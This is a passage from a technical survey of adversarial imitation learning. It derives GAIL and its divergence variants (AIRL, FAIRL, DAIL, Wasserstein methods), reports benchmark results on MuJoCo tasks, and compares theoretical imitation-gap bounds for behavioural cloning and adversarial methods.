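The penalty is an average over the expert's pairs, so it changes with the demonstrations. The bracket is 4.6 for a reward of 0.01, falls to its minimum of 1.4 at a reward of 0.69, and rises to 5.0 for a reward of 5. The penalty is therefore high when rewards on the expert's pairs are near zero. Very large rewards gain almost nothing, because the term ρ_E r in the penalty cancels the expert's return in the payoff. This cancellation keeps the distance finite.

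### The best discriminator

Subtracting the penalty from the payoff gives

U(π,r) − ψ(r) = Σ [ (ρ_E − ρ_π) r − ρ_E r + ρ_E log(1 − e^(−r)) ]

= Σ [ ρ_E log(1 − e^(−r)) − ρ_π r ].

Now define D(s,a) = 1 − e^(−r(s,a)), which lies between 0 and 1. Then r = −log(1 − D), and the expression becomes

Σ [ ρ_E log D + ρ_π log(1 − D) ].

This is the log-likelihood of a classifier that estimates the probability D(s,a) that a pair came from the expert. Choosing the best reward is therefore the same problem as training the best classifier, or discriminator. (Ho and Ermon define D as the probability that the pair came from the learner, so their formulas have D and 1 − D the other way round.)

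If D can take any value at each pair, the maximum comes from setting each derivative to zero:

ρ_E/D − ρ_π/(1 − D) = 0, so D* = ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π).

To see what remains, let m = (ρ_E + ρ_π)/2 be the average of the two occupancy measures, so that D* = ρ_E/(2m) and 1 − D* = ρ_π/(2m). Substituting these gives

Σ [ ρ_E log(ρ_E/2m) + ρ_π log(ρ_π/2m) ] = KL(ρ_E‖m) + KL(ρ_π‖m) − log 4,

where KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of difference that is zero only when p = q. The sum of the two KL terms is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. (Many authors halve it.) It is zero exactly when the learner's occupancy measure equals the expert's.

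| Pair | ρ_E | ρ_π | D* | Reward −log(1 − D*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 1.39 |
| Overtaking | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Tailgating | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

The log-likelihood of this classifier is −1.136, and adding log 4 gives a divergence of 0.250. In the game, the expert's return under these rewards is 1.058 and the learner's is 0.576, so the payoff is 0.482. Subtracting the penalty of 1.618 gives −1.136, the same as the log-likelihood.

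The learner can raise its return by cruising more and tailgating less. As it does so, D* for cruising falls towards 1/2 and the reward for cruising falls towards 0.69. Once the learner matches the expert, all three rewards are 0.69, so it can no longer raise its return by changing its behaviour.

### The algorithm

In a large environment neither occupancy measure is available as a table, so networks trained on samples stand in for the exact solutions.

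1. Start with the expert's trajectories, a policy network π and a classifier network D, both with random weights.
2. Run π in the environment and record its state-action pairs.
3. Take a gradient step on D that raises the average of log D(s,a) over the expert's pairs plus the average of log(1 − D(s,a)) over the learner's.
4. Give each of the learner's pairs the reward −log(1 − D(s,a)).
5. For each pair, estimate Q(s,a), the discounted total of these rewards from that point on.
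6. Take a policy step that makes actions with a high Q more probable, and return to step 2.

For step 6, Ho and Ermon used trust-region policy optimisation (TRPO). TRPO searches for the step that raises the return most while keeping the new action probabilities close to the old ones, measured by the KL divergence averaged over the states just visited. Because the estimates of Q come from noisy rollouts, one bad batch could ruin the policy without this limit. A small step also keeps the learner near the pairs D has just trained on.

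### Nine control tasks

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on three classic control problems and six tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, from a two-jointed arm (Reacher) to a three-dimensional humanoid with 376 observations and 17 controls. They trained the experts with TRPO on each task's true reward. The learners received only samples of the experts' trajectories, each with about 50 state-action pairs.

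The baselines were behavioural cloning and two versions of the gradient method of Ho, Gupta and Ermon. One used linear rewards with weight vectors of length at most 1, as in Abbeel and Ng's work, and the other used the non-negative weights of Syed and Schapire. All policies had the same architecture, and the two linear methods had as much interaction with the environment as GAIL. The table gives average returns under the true reward for the smallest dataset in seven of the tasks.

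| Task | Trajectories | Expert | Cloning | Linear, length at most 1 | Linear, non-negative | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 1 | 200 | 72 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Mountain Car | 1 | −98.8 | −136.8 | −101.0 | −115.5 | −101.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | 4,463 | −494 | 734 | 1,008 | 4,516 |
| Hopper | 4 | 3,571 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,065 | 3,614 |
| Walker | 4 | 6,717 | 32 | 3,648 | 4,946 | 4,878 |
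| Ant | 4 | 4,228 | 1,612 | −2,053 | −5,744 | 3,187 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 5,096 | 10,201 |

On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1, GAIL exceeded 0.7 in every setting except Reacher with four trajectories. On Humanoid it matched the expert with 80, 160 and 240 trajectories, while cloning reached only 59% with 240. Linear rewards were also sufficient on Hopper and the classic problems, but on Ant they produced policies worse than random.

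On Reacher, behavioral cloning needed less data than GAIL. With four trajectories, cloning scored −11.0, against −4.1 for the expert, −43.2 for a random policy and −67.2 for GAIL. A small entropy bonus raised GAIL's score to −32.4, still far below cloning's. With 11 trajectories, GAIL and cloning scored about the same.

Some of the smaller differences mean little, because the averages for the five walking and running tasks cover 50 trajectories but apparently only one trained policy per setting. Cloning on Walker scored 5,947 with 11 expert trajectories and 1,264 with 18, so the variation between training runs must have been large. The experts were also policies that TRPO had found, so a learner trained with TRPO could probably represent them, which can't be assumed when people provide the demonstrations.

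GAIL needed few demonstrations but used the simulator heavily. The Humanoid runs took 1,500 rounds of 50,000 state-action pairs each, or 75 million in total, to imitate as few as 4,000 expert pairs. Ho and Ermon report that this was comparable to what TRPO needed to train the experts from the true reward.

### The environment between the two networks

GAIL's classifier has the same objective as the discriminator in the original generative adversarial network (GAN), with the learner's state-action pairs as the generated data and the demonstrations as the real data.

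The analogy with GANs does not hold for how the policy player learns. A GAN generator is a differentiable function from noise z to an image x = G(z). The discriminator's gradient shows how its output would change with each pixel, and the chain rule carries this gradient back to the generator's weights. The generator's update can therefore use an exact direction for improving each sample.

A policy network outputs only actions. The environment produces the next state, and the learner usually has no formula for it. The classifier's gradient might show that a walking robot's score would improve if its foot were higher, but not which earlier motor commands would have raised it. GAIL therefore treats the classifier's output as a plain number and uses the policy gradient

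E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) Q(sₜ,aₜ) ],

which requires only the learner's own action probabilities and the rewards that followed. It must find good actions by trying them, which explains much of the cost in simulated steps. It must also give an action credit for its consequences, since the classifier may score an action well even when the action leads to states the expert never visits.

A learned model of the environment can supply the missing derivatives. *LocoMuJoCo* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2026) includes one such method, SuperMimic, in its library for training simulated humanoids. SuperMimic fits a model to the simulator's transitions and improves the policy by backpropagating through short imagined rollouts. It follows a reference motion and has no discriminator, so its training is not a minimax game.

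### Other divergences

The Jensen–Shannon divergence arises from the logistic loss, the usual loss for a classifier. In an appendix, Ho and Ermon show that any strictly decreasing convex loss yields a penalty in the same way. The resulting distance is always an f-divergence,

D_f(ρ_E‖ρ_π) = Σ ρ_π f(ρ_E/ρ_π), where f is convex and f(1) = 0.

The exponential loss, for instance, gives the squared Hellinger distance, Σ (√ρ_E − √ρ_π)², which is 0.26 in the car example.

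Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, give a penalty for every f-divergence. The corresponding game rests on a lower bound that *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective* (2022) also uses:

D_f(ρ_E‖ρ_π) ≥ E_expert[T(s,a)] − E_learner[f*(T(s,a))] for any function T.

The reward player chooses T to maximize the right-hand side, and the best choice is T = f′(ρ_E/ρ_π). The policy player uses f*(T) as its reward.

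In practice one classifier can serve several divergences, because the log-odds of the best discriminator are

ℓ = log( D*/(1 − D*) ) = log(ρ_E/ρ_π).

Only the formula that turns ℓ into a reward has to change. The best-known alternative to GAIL is adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduced it with ℓ itself as the reward. The table applies formulas collected in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) to the three pairs from the car example.

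| Method | Divergence | Reward | Cruising | Overtaking | Tailgating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | Jensen–Shannon | log(1 + e^ℓ) | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| AIRL | Reverse KL, KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E) | ℓ | 1.10 | 0 | −1.61 |
| FAIRL | Forward KL, KL(ρ_E‖ρ_π) | −ℓe^ℓ | −3.30 | 0 | 0.32 |
| DAIL | None | ½ D* (1 + tanh ℓ) | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

According to *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020), researchers often prefer the reverse KL, because a learner that minimises the forward KL may behave dangerously while trying to cover everything the expert does.

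FAIRL, Ghasemipour and colleagues' method for minimizing the forward KL divergence, uses a reward whose average over the learner's pairs is exactly minus that divergence. But a policy step holds the reward fixed, and in the example the fixed reward discourages cruising, which the learner already does too rarely. Chirra and colleagues found that FAIRL performed poorly on both of their groups of tasks, and they attribute this to the reward's steep, unbounded fall when ℓ is positive.

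Ghasemipour and colleagues built FAIRL to test why adversarial methods beat cloning. Cloning minimises a forward KL between action probabilities in the expert's states. GAIL and AIRL use a different divergence and make the learner match the expert's states as well as its actions. FAIRL also matches the states but keeps the forward KL. From experiments with all three kinds of method, Ghasemipour and colleagues concluded that matching the states contributed most to the adversarial methods' advantage.

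DAIL's formula came from an automated search. Chirra and colleagues had a language model write and recombine 200 candidate formulas, trained a policy with each one on a simplified Space Invaders game, and kept the formulas whose policies ended closest to the expert. The winner beat GAIL's average return on that game by 12.5% and also did well on games and robots outside the search. They attribute this partly to the formula giving almost no reward for bad behaviour. At ℓ = −2, which they associate with nearly random play, DAIL's reward is 0.002, while GAIL's is 0.13. GAIL did better in two of the five settings they tried for regularising the classifier, including the one with no regularisation. DAIL's formula does not correspond to any f-divergence, so the theory above does not cover it.

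#### Wasserstein distance

An f-divergence depends only on the ratio ρ_E/ρ_π at each state-action pair. It does not measure how far the learner's states are from the expert's, and it can stop changing once the two sets no longer overlap. The Wasserstein distance does measure how far apart they are. It comes from a hard limit on the reward's slope, which is similar to apprenticeship learning's limit on the weights but allows far more rewards.

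Some methods compute this distance without a discriminator. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) describes one of them, Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning, as directly minimising the distance between the expert's and learner's trajectories.

The result depends on how the designer measures distance between states. In a maze, two points on opposite sides of a wall are close in a straight line but may be many steps apart. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) instead measures distance in a learned representation of the states, which makes its rewards in a test maze better reflect the environment's dynamics. The method trains on Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker and Ant from a single expert trajectory that records states but no actions.

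### Recovering a reusable reward

When GAIL reaches its equilibrium, D is 1/2 everywhere and the reward is constant. Training has then produced only a policy, which may fail if the environment changes. Fu and colleagues wanted a reward that could train a new policy in the changed environment.

AIRL builds the current policy into the classifier:

D(s,a) = e^(f(s,a)) / ( e^(f(s,a)) + π(a|s) ).

The network learns f, and the learner already knows π(a|s). The policy's reward simplifies to

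log D − log(1 − D) = f(s,a) − log π(a|s),

whose total along the learner's trajectories is, on average, its return under f plus its causal entropy. At the equilibrium D is again 1/2, but now e^f = π_E(a|s), so f = log π_E(a|s) and still carries information about the expert.

This function can train a new policy in the original environment, but it may not transfer to a different one. The log-probability of an action reflects how good the action was in the original environment. If the expert always turned left because a wall blocked the right, f penalises turning right, even after someone moves the wall to the left.

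The underlying ambiguity is known as reward shaping. Take any function Φ of the state and define

r̂ = r(s,a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If Φ is bounded, the added terms cancel over an infinite trajectory and leave only −Φ(s₀), which does not depend on the policy. The rewards r and r̂ therefore have the same optimal policies and cannot be distinguished using demonstrations from one environment. If the learner stores r̂ as a function of state and action, Φ(s′) refers to the state that the action led to in the original environment. In a new environment the action may lead to a different state, and then the terms no longer cancel.

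Fu and colleagues therefore split the learned function into two networks:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The network h can absorb the shaping, and g cannot encode which action to take because it depends only on the state. They prove that if transitions are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, then g equals the true reward and h equals the optimal value function, each up to a constant. The proof also requires that chains of links connect all states, where two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. Conversely, they show that only rewards that depend on the state alone can keep the same optimal policy under every possible change in the dynamics.

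Two transfer tests support this. In the first, a point had to reach a goal in a maze after the wall had moved to block the old route. In the second, a four-legged "ant" had to run with two of its legs shrunk and disabled. The average returns come from *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

| What carries over | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL's policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |
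| AIRL's reward, using state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL's reward, using state only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

The state-only reward was almost as good as the true one in the maze. The ant learned to turn around and crawl on its hind legs, but its return was well under half that of an ant trained on the true reward.

On ordinary imitation tasks, where nothing changed between training and testing, AIRL and GAIL performed about equally. On HalfCheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 and GAIL scored 1,643. On Ant, AIRL scored 1,239 and GAIL scored 1,359. The state-only version of AIRL scored 892 on HalfCheetah, so making the reward depend only on the state, which helps with transfer, can hurt imitation.

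### What newer methods reach

The 2016 results are now mainly of historical interest. IQ-Learn later needed only one demonstration on the simulated humanoid, and the 75 million steps of the original Humanoid runs are no longer a serious obstacle in simulation. LocoMuJoCo can simulate about 730,000 steps per second of a humanoid robot on one consumer graphics card, so 75 million steps would take under two minutes, not counting the time to update the networks. Collecting that many steps on a physical robot is still difficult.

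Ho and Ermon expected that starting from a cloned policy would speed GAIL up considerably. Later experiments found little benefit, and Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, explain why. Their bound on the imitation gap after K rounds includes the term

(1/K) [ (J_r(π_E) − J_r(π₁)) − (J_r₁(π_E) − J_r₁(π₁)) ],

where r is the true reward, r₁ is the initial reward and π₁ is the initial policy. A good π₁ does not make this term small if r₁ is random, because the first policy updates follow a reward that has nothing to do with the task and can undo what cloning achieved.

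Their remedy is to use the cloned policy π₁ twice, as the initial policy and, through r₁(s,a) = log π₁(a|s), as the initial reward. If the expert is optimal for the true reward plus an entropy bonus, log π_E is a shaped version of the true reward. Shaping does not change the difference between two policies' returns, so this reward is good enough to start from. On eight simulated control tasks, initialising only the policy gave learning curves similar to those of ordinary adversarial training. Initialising both the policy and the reward made learning faster and more stable, and on four of the tasks the learner came close to the expert's performance with far fewer interactions than earlier methods. The proof covers only environments small enough for a table to hold every state and action.

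Newer methods that avoid the minimax game have not consistently replaced adversarial ones. Chirra and colleagues describe the results of two such methods, IQ-Learn and ValueDICE, as mixed, with adversarial methods often comparable or better. A 2025 survey by Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, still treats adversarial methods and cloning as the two main branches of imitation from states and actions. But GAIL is not reliable on every kind of task. In the robot manipulation experiments of *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling*, it trained unstably and had low final success rates on most tasks.

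For humanoid robots, Al-Hafez and colleagues recommend GAIL when there are demonstrations but no hand-written reward, and when the robot need not follow a motion frame by frame. They now train GAIL's policy with proximal policy optimisation, a simpler successor to TRPO. Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), a method derived from GAIL, applies the classifier to pairs of successive states and adds its output to a task reward, such as one for walking at a given speed. The task reward determines what the robot does, and the classifier keeps its style close to the recorded motion. When the robot has to reproduce a particular clip, the library by default rewards it at each step for staying close to the reference, without an adversary. A tracking policy trained in the library carried out a 43-second whole-body motion on a real humanoid.

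## What a near-equilibrium guarantees and how much data it takes

Training usually stops before either player has reached its best choice, so the final policy π̂ and reward f̂ form only an approximate saddle point. Suppose the duality gap of this pair is at most ε. If the policy class contains the expert, then

max over f of U(π̂,f) ≤ min over π of U(π,f̂) + ε ≤ U(π_E,f̂) + ε = ε,

because the expert's lead over itself is zero under any reward. The learner's worst payoff is therefore at most ε. How much return this can cost over a long task depends on what the payoff compares.

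### Three payoffs

Swamy and colleagues sort imitation methods by the kind of moment they match and by whose states they match it in. For a task of T steps without discounting, the payoffs are:

- **Rewards on both players' own trajectories:** U₁(π,f) = (1/T) ( E_expert[Σₜ f(sₜ,aₜ)] − E_learner[Σₜ f(sₜ,aₜ)] )
- **Action values in the expert's states:** U₂(π,f) = (1/T) E_expert[ Σₜ ( f(sₜ,aₜ) − E_{a∼π} f(sₜ,a) ) ]
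- **Action values in the learner's states:** U₃(π,f) = (1/T) E_learner[ Σₜ ( E_{a∼π_E} f(sₜ,a) − f(sₜ,aₜ) ) ]

In U₁, f stands for a reward. In U₂ and U₃, it stands for an action value Q(s,a), the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and then following the learner's policy (U₂) or the expert's policy (U₃).

Computing U₁ requires running the learner in the environment, as GAIL does. Recorded demonstrations are enough for U₂, which covers behavioural cloning and AdVIL. U₃ requires both the environment and an expert who will say what to do in any state the learner reaches, as in Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's DAgger.

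The performance difference lemma connects action values to returns. Let V_π(s) be the average of Q_π(s,a) over the learner's actions. On the expert's trajectories, Q_π(sₜ,aₜ) is the current reward plus the expected V_π(sₜ₊₁), so

E_expert[ Σₜ (Q_π(sₜ,aₜ) − V_π(sₜ)) ] = E_expert[ Σₜ r(sₜ,aₜ) ] + E_expert[ Σₜ (V_π(sₜ₊₁) − V_π(sₜ)) ]

= J(π_E) − J(π).

In the second sum every intermediate value cancels and only −V_π(s₁) remains, whose average is −J(π). Exchanging the roles of the two policies gives

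J(π_E) − J(π) = E_learner[ Σₜ (V_E(sₜ) − Q_E(sₜ,aₜ)) ],

where V_E and Q_E are the expert's values. The imitation gap therefore equals T·U₁(π,r), T·U₂(π,Q_π) and T·U₃(π,Q_E).

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, U₁ is at most 1 and U₂ is at most T. U₃ is at most H, the largest change that one arbitrary action can make to the return if the expert acts afterward. From here on, let ε be the learner's worst payoff as a fraction of the corresponding upper bound. The bounds follow by multiplication.

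| Payoff | Needs the environment | Needs an expert to query | Imitation gap at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| U₁, rewards | Yes | No | εT |
| U₂, action values in the expert's states | No | No | εT² |
| U₃, action values in the learner's states | Yes | Yes | εHT |

Swamy and colleagues scale the functions differently, which adds a factor of 2 to the first two bounds. They also prove that these bounds have the right order by showing that for each there is a task where a learner with error ε does that badly.

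### A path along a cliff

Their example for both is a path along a cliff. In a version with T = 100, a walker earns 1 for each step on the path. A walker who steps off earns nothing for that step or any later one, because there is no way back up. The learner copies the expert except at the first step, where it steps off with probability p, so its imitation gap is 100p. Suppose training stops at ε = 0.001.

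When the reward player chooses rewards, it can give 1 for every step on the path, and a learner that falls misses all 100 of these rewards. The payoff is p, so p is 0.001 and the imitation gap is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1.

When the reward player uses action values in the expert's states, the payoff includes no states from the bottom of the cliff. The mistake appears at one step out of 100, so the payoff is only p/100 of its maximum. Training can stop with p = 0.1 and an imitation gap of 10.

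Querying the expert does not help here, because a fall loses the whole return even if the expert takes over immediately. H is therefore 100, and the bound εHT is again 10, which the learner with p = 0.1 reaches.

In another of their examples, the goal is to spend time in one state, and the expert can return there in a single step after a mistake. H is then 1, so the bound with queries falls to 0.1. The bound without queries or access to the environment stays at 10, because a learner that has seen no demonstrations from the wrong state may keep making errors there until the end.

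### Recoverability

Swamy and colleagues call a problem H-recoverable if no single action changes the expert's expected total reward by H or more, under any reward function in the class. Whether a problem is H-recoverable depends on both the expert and the reward class. If the rewards on the cliff path penalised stepping off but not the time spent at the bottom, the same fall would lower the total by 1.

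When H is close to T, even the methods with the better bounds need an extremely accurate policy. Suppose the learner on the cliff path steps off with probability 0.001 at every step. Its expected loss is 4.9 over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. Swamy and colleagues prove that there are problems in which an error rate of κ in each state leads to a loss of order κT², whatever feedback the learner trained on.

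This is consistent with the bound εT. The walker's payoff in the reward game is 4.9/100 = 0.049, and multiplying it by T = 100 gives the loss of 4.9. To bring the loss down to 0.1, the learner would have to step off less than once in about 50,000 steps. Matching rewards lets the learner account for the long-run loss from its mistakes, but it must still make them that rarely.

Many benchmark tasks are more forgiving. Swamy and colleagues tested cloning on two simulated tasks, and it reached the expert's level on both with enough demonstrations. On HalfCheetah, their reward-matching method AdRIL needed far fewer demonstrations than cloning.

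### Few demonstrations, few rollouts, imperfect play

In practice the players have N demonstrations and K rollouts of the learner, and they play the game on sample averages Ĵ. For every reward f,

J_f(π_E) − J_f(π) = [Ĵ_f(π_E) − Ĵ_f(π)] + [J_f(π_E) − Ĵ_f(π_E)] + [Ĵ_f(π) − J_f(π)].

The first bracket is the game's payoff on the samples. Better play reduces it, and with a no-regret reward player and one rollout per round, the error typically falls as 1/√K.

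The second bracket is the error from having few demonstrations, and more training cannot remove it. With 1,000 possible rewards, T = 100 and N = 100, Hoeffding's inequality limits this error to 23 for all the rewards at once, with probability 95%. With 10,000 demonstrations the limit is 2.3. The numbers of demonstrations required by Abbeel and Ng and by Syed and Schapire keep this error small. The error grows with the size of the reward class, which is one reason a very rich class can overfit.

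The third bracket comes from having few rollouts. The learner also needs rollouts to learn what its actions do, and this often takes more of them. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) proves a lower bound for environments whose transitions and rewards are linear in d features. Even a learner that knows the expert's feature expectations exactly needs at least on the order of d/((1−γ)²g²) rollouts to reach an imitation gap of g. For d = 10, γ = 0.9 and a gap of 0.1, which is 1% of the largest possible return, this is 100,000 rollouts, up to a constant factor.

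### Limits for small tasks

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) studies how small an imitation gap any method can guarantee from N demonstrations. The task has S states and T steps, and the expert may use a different rule at each step. The table gives the results for a deterministic expert, up to constants, with an example for S = 50, T = 100 and N = 10,000.

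| The learner has | Best guarantee | Lower limit | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | ST²/N | ST²/N | 50 and 50 |
| An expert to query for N episodes | ST²/N | ST²/N | 50 and 50 |
| Demonstrations and the transition probabilities | Smaller of ST^(3/2)/N and T√(S/N) | ST/N | 5 and 0.5 |

Plain cloning achieves the first guarantee, so no other method can improve on it in the worst case without more information. Earlier work had not settled this. Ross and Bagnell described a task on which a learner with a given error rate does badly, but Rajaraman and colleagues point out that cloning solves it perfectly from a single demonstration.

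Querying the expert does not improve the worst case either. In a state the learner has never visited, it has no information about the expert's action or where its own actions lead. In the task used to prove the lower bound, a wrong guess in such a state reduces reward for the rest of the episode, so the task is not recoverable.

Knowing the transition probabilities does help. The method for the third row copies the expert in states that the demonstrations cover. In other states, it chooses actions that bring its distribution of states and actions close to the expert's, much as the policy player does. This improves on cloning by a factor of at least √T. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) proves a new lower bound for this setting using a task with only three states. When the expert acts randomly, cloning's guarantee is ST² log(N)/N,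 and Rajaraman and colleagues have no better one for known transitions.

### What cloning achieves with the log loss

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) questioned whether the performance gap between a cloned policy and the expert must grow quadratically with task length. They study cloning with its usual log loss, which sums over a trajectory to the negative log-probability of the expert's choices. Cloning with this loss is therefore maximum-likelihood estimation from N independent trajectories.

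Let R be the largest possible total reward, and let the policy class Π be finite and contain a deterministic expert. With probability at least 1−δ,

J(π_E) − J(π̂) ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / N.

The length T does not appear. If each step can earn up to 1, then R = T and the bound is linear in T. The proof has three steps:

1. Let q be the probability that the learner's choices differ from the expert's at least once in an episode. Until the first difference both would be in the same states, so q is the same whichever of them is in control.
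2. If the choices never differ, the returns are equal. If they do, the learner loses at most R. The imitation gap is therefore at most Rq.
3. The squared Hellinger distance between the two distributions over trajectories is at least q/4, and maximum likelihood keeps this distance below 2 log(|Π|/δ)/N.

The older analysis starts from the average error per step, so it must allow for all the error falling on the first step, as it did on the cliff path. The log loss makes that outcome unlikely. If 100 demonstrations all stay on the path, a policy that steps off 10% of the time assigns them only 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, of the probability that the expert's policy assigns them.

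How this fits with the tabular limits depends on the size of Π, measured by c(Π). For a finite class, c(Π) is log|Π|, and for an infinite class it is the logarithm of the number of policies needed to approximate all of them. With S states and A actions, c(Π) is S log A if the policy uses the same rule at every step and TS log A if the rule can change. In the earlier example with A = 4, the bound without its constant is 0.7 if the rule is fixed and 69 if it can change. The quadratic growth returns when nothing learned at one step carries over to the next. A neural network normally uses the same weights at every step, so Foster and colleagues regard the fixed-rule case as the relevant one in practice.

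They also prove that no method can improve on order T/N for every policy class. This holds even if the method can query the expert and knows the transitions, and even if H = 1. The proof uses only two states, two actions and two candidate policies.

If the expert is stochastic, the imitation gap shrinks more slowly, as √(σ²c(Π)/N). The variance σ² measures how much the expert's own choices change its expected return. It can be as large as R², and then the number of demonstrations must grow with T² again. If no single action changes the expected return by more than 1, σ² is at most T, and linear growth in T is enough. Foster and colleagues prove that the dependence on σ² is unavoidable, even if the learner can query the expert.

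Their experiments agree with the theory. They trained cloned policies for a simulated walker and an Atari game at several episode lengths, rescaling the rewards to keep the expert's total constant. Longer episodes did not increase the imitation gap by much. The gap did grow on a task of closing brackets in the right order, apparently because longer sequences require a more complex policy. Each learner had the same network architecture as its expert, which guaranteed that the policy class contained the expert, but there is no such guarantee when a person provides the demonstrations.

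### What interaction still buys

Foster and colleagues compare cloning mainly with methods that query the expert. Queries still help with some policy classes. For example, if the policy has separate parameters for each step, a log-loss version of DAgger replaces R in the bound with H.

Queries can also make the learning problem simpler. In one of Foster and colleagues' two-step tasks, the expert's first action follows a very complicated rule, but the second action can repair any mistake. Cloning has to learn that rule, while a learner with queries can ignore it and learn the repair, from a number of episodes that does not depend on how complicated the rule is. In another task, a state that the expert never visits reveals which of two policies the expert is using, and a learner that explores can go there on purpose. Foster and colleagues call both tasks somewhat contrived.

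Methods such as GAIL interact with the environment but never query the expert, so the case for them has to rest on something else. One argument is that the policy class may not contain the expert. If even the closest policy in the class disagrees with the expert on a fraction e of steps, cloning that minimises the number of disagreements has a guarantee of order RT(c(Π)/N + e). Foster and colleagues note that this is tight in general. With e = 0.001 and R = T = 100, an error of 10 remains however many demonstrations there are. The game measures returns on the learner's own trajectories, so a policy that cannot copy the expert everywhere can learn to make its mistakes where they cost least. (Cloning also avoids the factor T if some policy in the class is close to the expert in a stricter sense, over whole trajectories.)

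The other argument is about the relative sizes of the reward class F and the policy class Π. Cloning has to find the expert in Π, while the game only has to match the expert under the rewards in F. If a few features describe the reward but the resulting behaviour is complicated, c(F) can be much smaller than c(Π).

### Guarantees for large reward classes

Most earlier theory for the game covered only small tables or linear functions. OPT-AIL, a method from Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Provably and Practically Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with General Function Approximation*, has a guarantee for more general classes. Each round has four steps:

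1. Run the current policy once and store the trajectory.
2. Update the reward with a no-regret algorithm.
3. Fit an action-value function to all stored trajectories under the new reward, with a bonus for functions that promise a high value at the start.
4. Choose the action with the highest value in every state.

The bonus in step 3 makes the learner explore. Where the data do not rule out a high value, the learner acts as if the value is high and so collects data that test this. At the end, it draws one of the K policies at random.

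The bound applies to the imitation gap under the true reward. The error from demonstrations is of order T√(c(F)/N), and the error from rollouts is of order T²√(D·(c(Q) + c(F))/K), where c(Q) is the size of the class of action-value functions and D measures how hard the environment is to explore. The proof assumes that F contains the true reward, and that the class of action-value functions contains the optimal one for every reward in F and is closed under the planning update. When T = 100, reducing the rollout error to 1 takes at least 100 million rollouts by this bound, because the number of rollouts scales with T⁴. The theorem shows that the amount of data needed grows only polynomially, but it can't be used to estimate how many rollouts a real run needs.

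Xu and colleagues also cite a result that, in small tabular problems, the imitation gap of adversarial methods is at most of order √(S/N), regardless of the task's length. The result applies only to a special class of environments, but it helps explain why these methods often beat cloning when there are few demonstrations.

Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, replace the action-value function with a learned model of the environment. Their method, MB-AIL, keeps every model that fits the observed transitions nearly as well as the best one, and plans in the one with the highest predicted return. They assume the reward and model classes contain the true reward and the true transitions, and they scale rewards so that an episode's total is at most 1.

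Their bound covers the largest imitation gap under any reward in F, so it also covers the gap under the true reward. The error from demonstrations is of order √(σ_E²c(F)/N) + c(F)/N, where σ_E² is the variance of the expert's return. Bounds that depend on a variance like this are called second-order. If neither the expert nor the environment is random, only the c(F)/N term remains. The error from rollouts also depends on the variance, but a term of order 1/√K remains from the reward player's learning.

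This variance includes randomness in the environment, which does not affect cloning when the expert is deterministic. Suppose a deterministic expert acts in a random environment, with c(Π) = 1,000, c(F) = 10 and σ_E² = 0.25. The numbers of demonstrations needed, ignoring constants and logarithms, are as follows.

| Target imitation gap | Cloning | MB-AIL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20,000 | 1,200 |
| 0.001 | 1 million | 2.5 million |

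The game needs far fewer demonstrations than cloning to match the expert roughly, because the reward class is small. For a very close match, cloning needs fewer, because the game also has to average out the randomness in the expert's trajectories. If F contains only one reward, the game is ordinary reinforcement learning and needs no demonstrations.

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound on rollouts, and their method matches it up to logarithmic factors when demonstrations are very few. The bound contains a factor of e^(−N), so it weakens quickly as N grows. At N = 20, this factor is about 2 in a billion.

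In their experiments, each method had 64 expert trajectories. The returns are averages over three training runs.

| Task | Expert | Cloning | GAIL | OPT-AIL | MB-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,609 | 2,857 | 3,212 | 3,439 | 3,451 |
| Walker | 4,637 | 2,697 | 3,777 | 4,238 | 4,170 |
| Humanoid | 5,885 | 343 | 1,614 | 2,014 | 5,816 |

Behavioral cloning came last on every task, even though its theoretical rate in N is good. That rate doesn't guarantee low error with 64 demonstrations if c(Π) is large, as it probably is for a humanoid's policy.

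### Faster rates for other quantities

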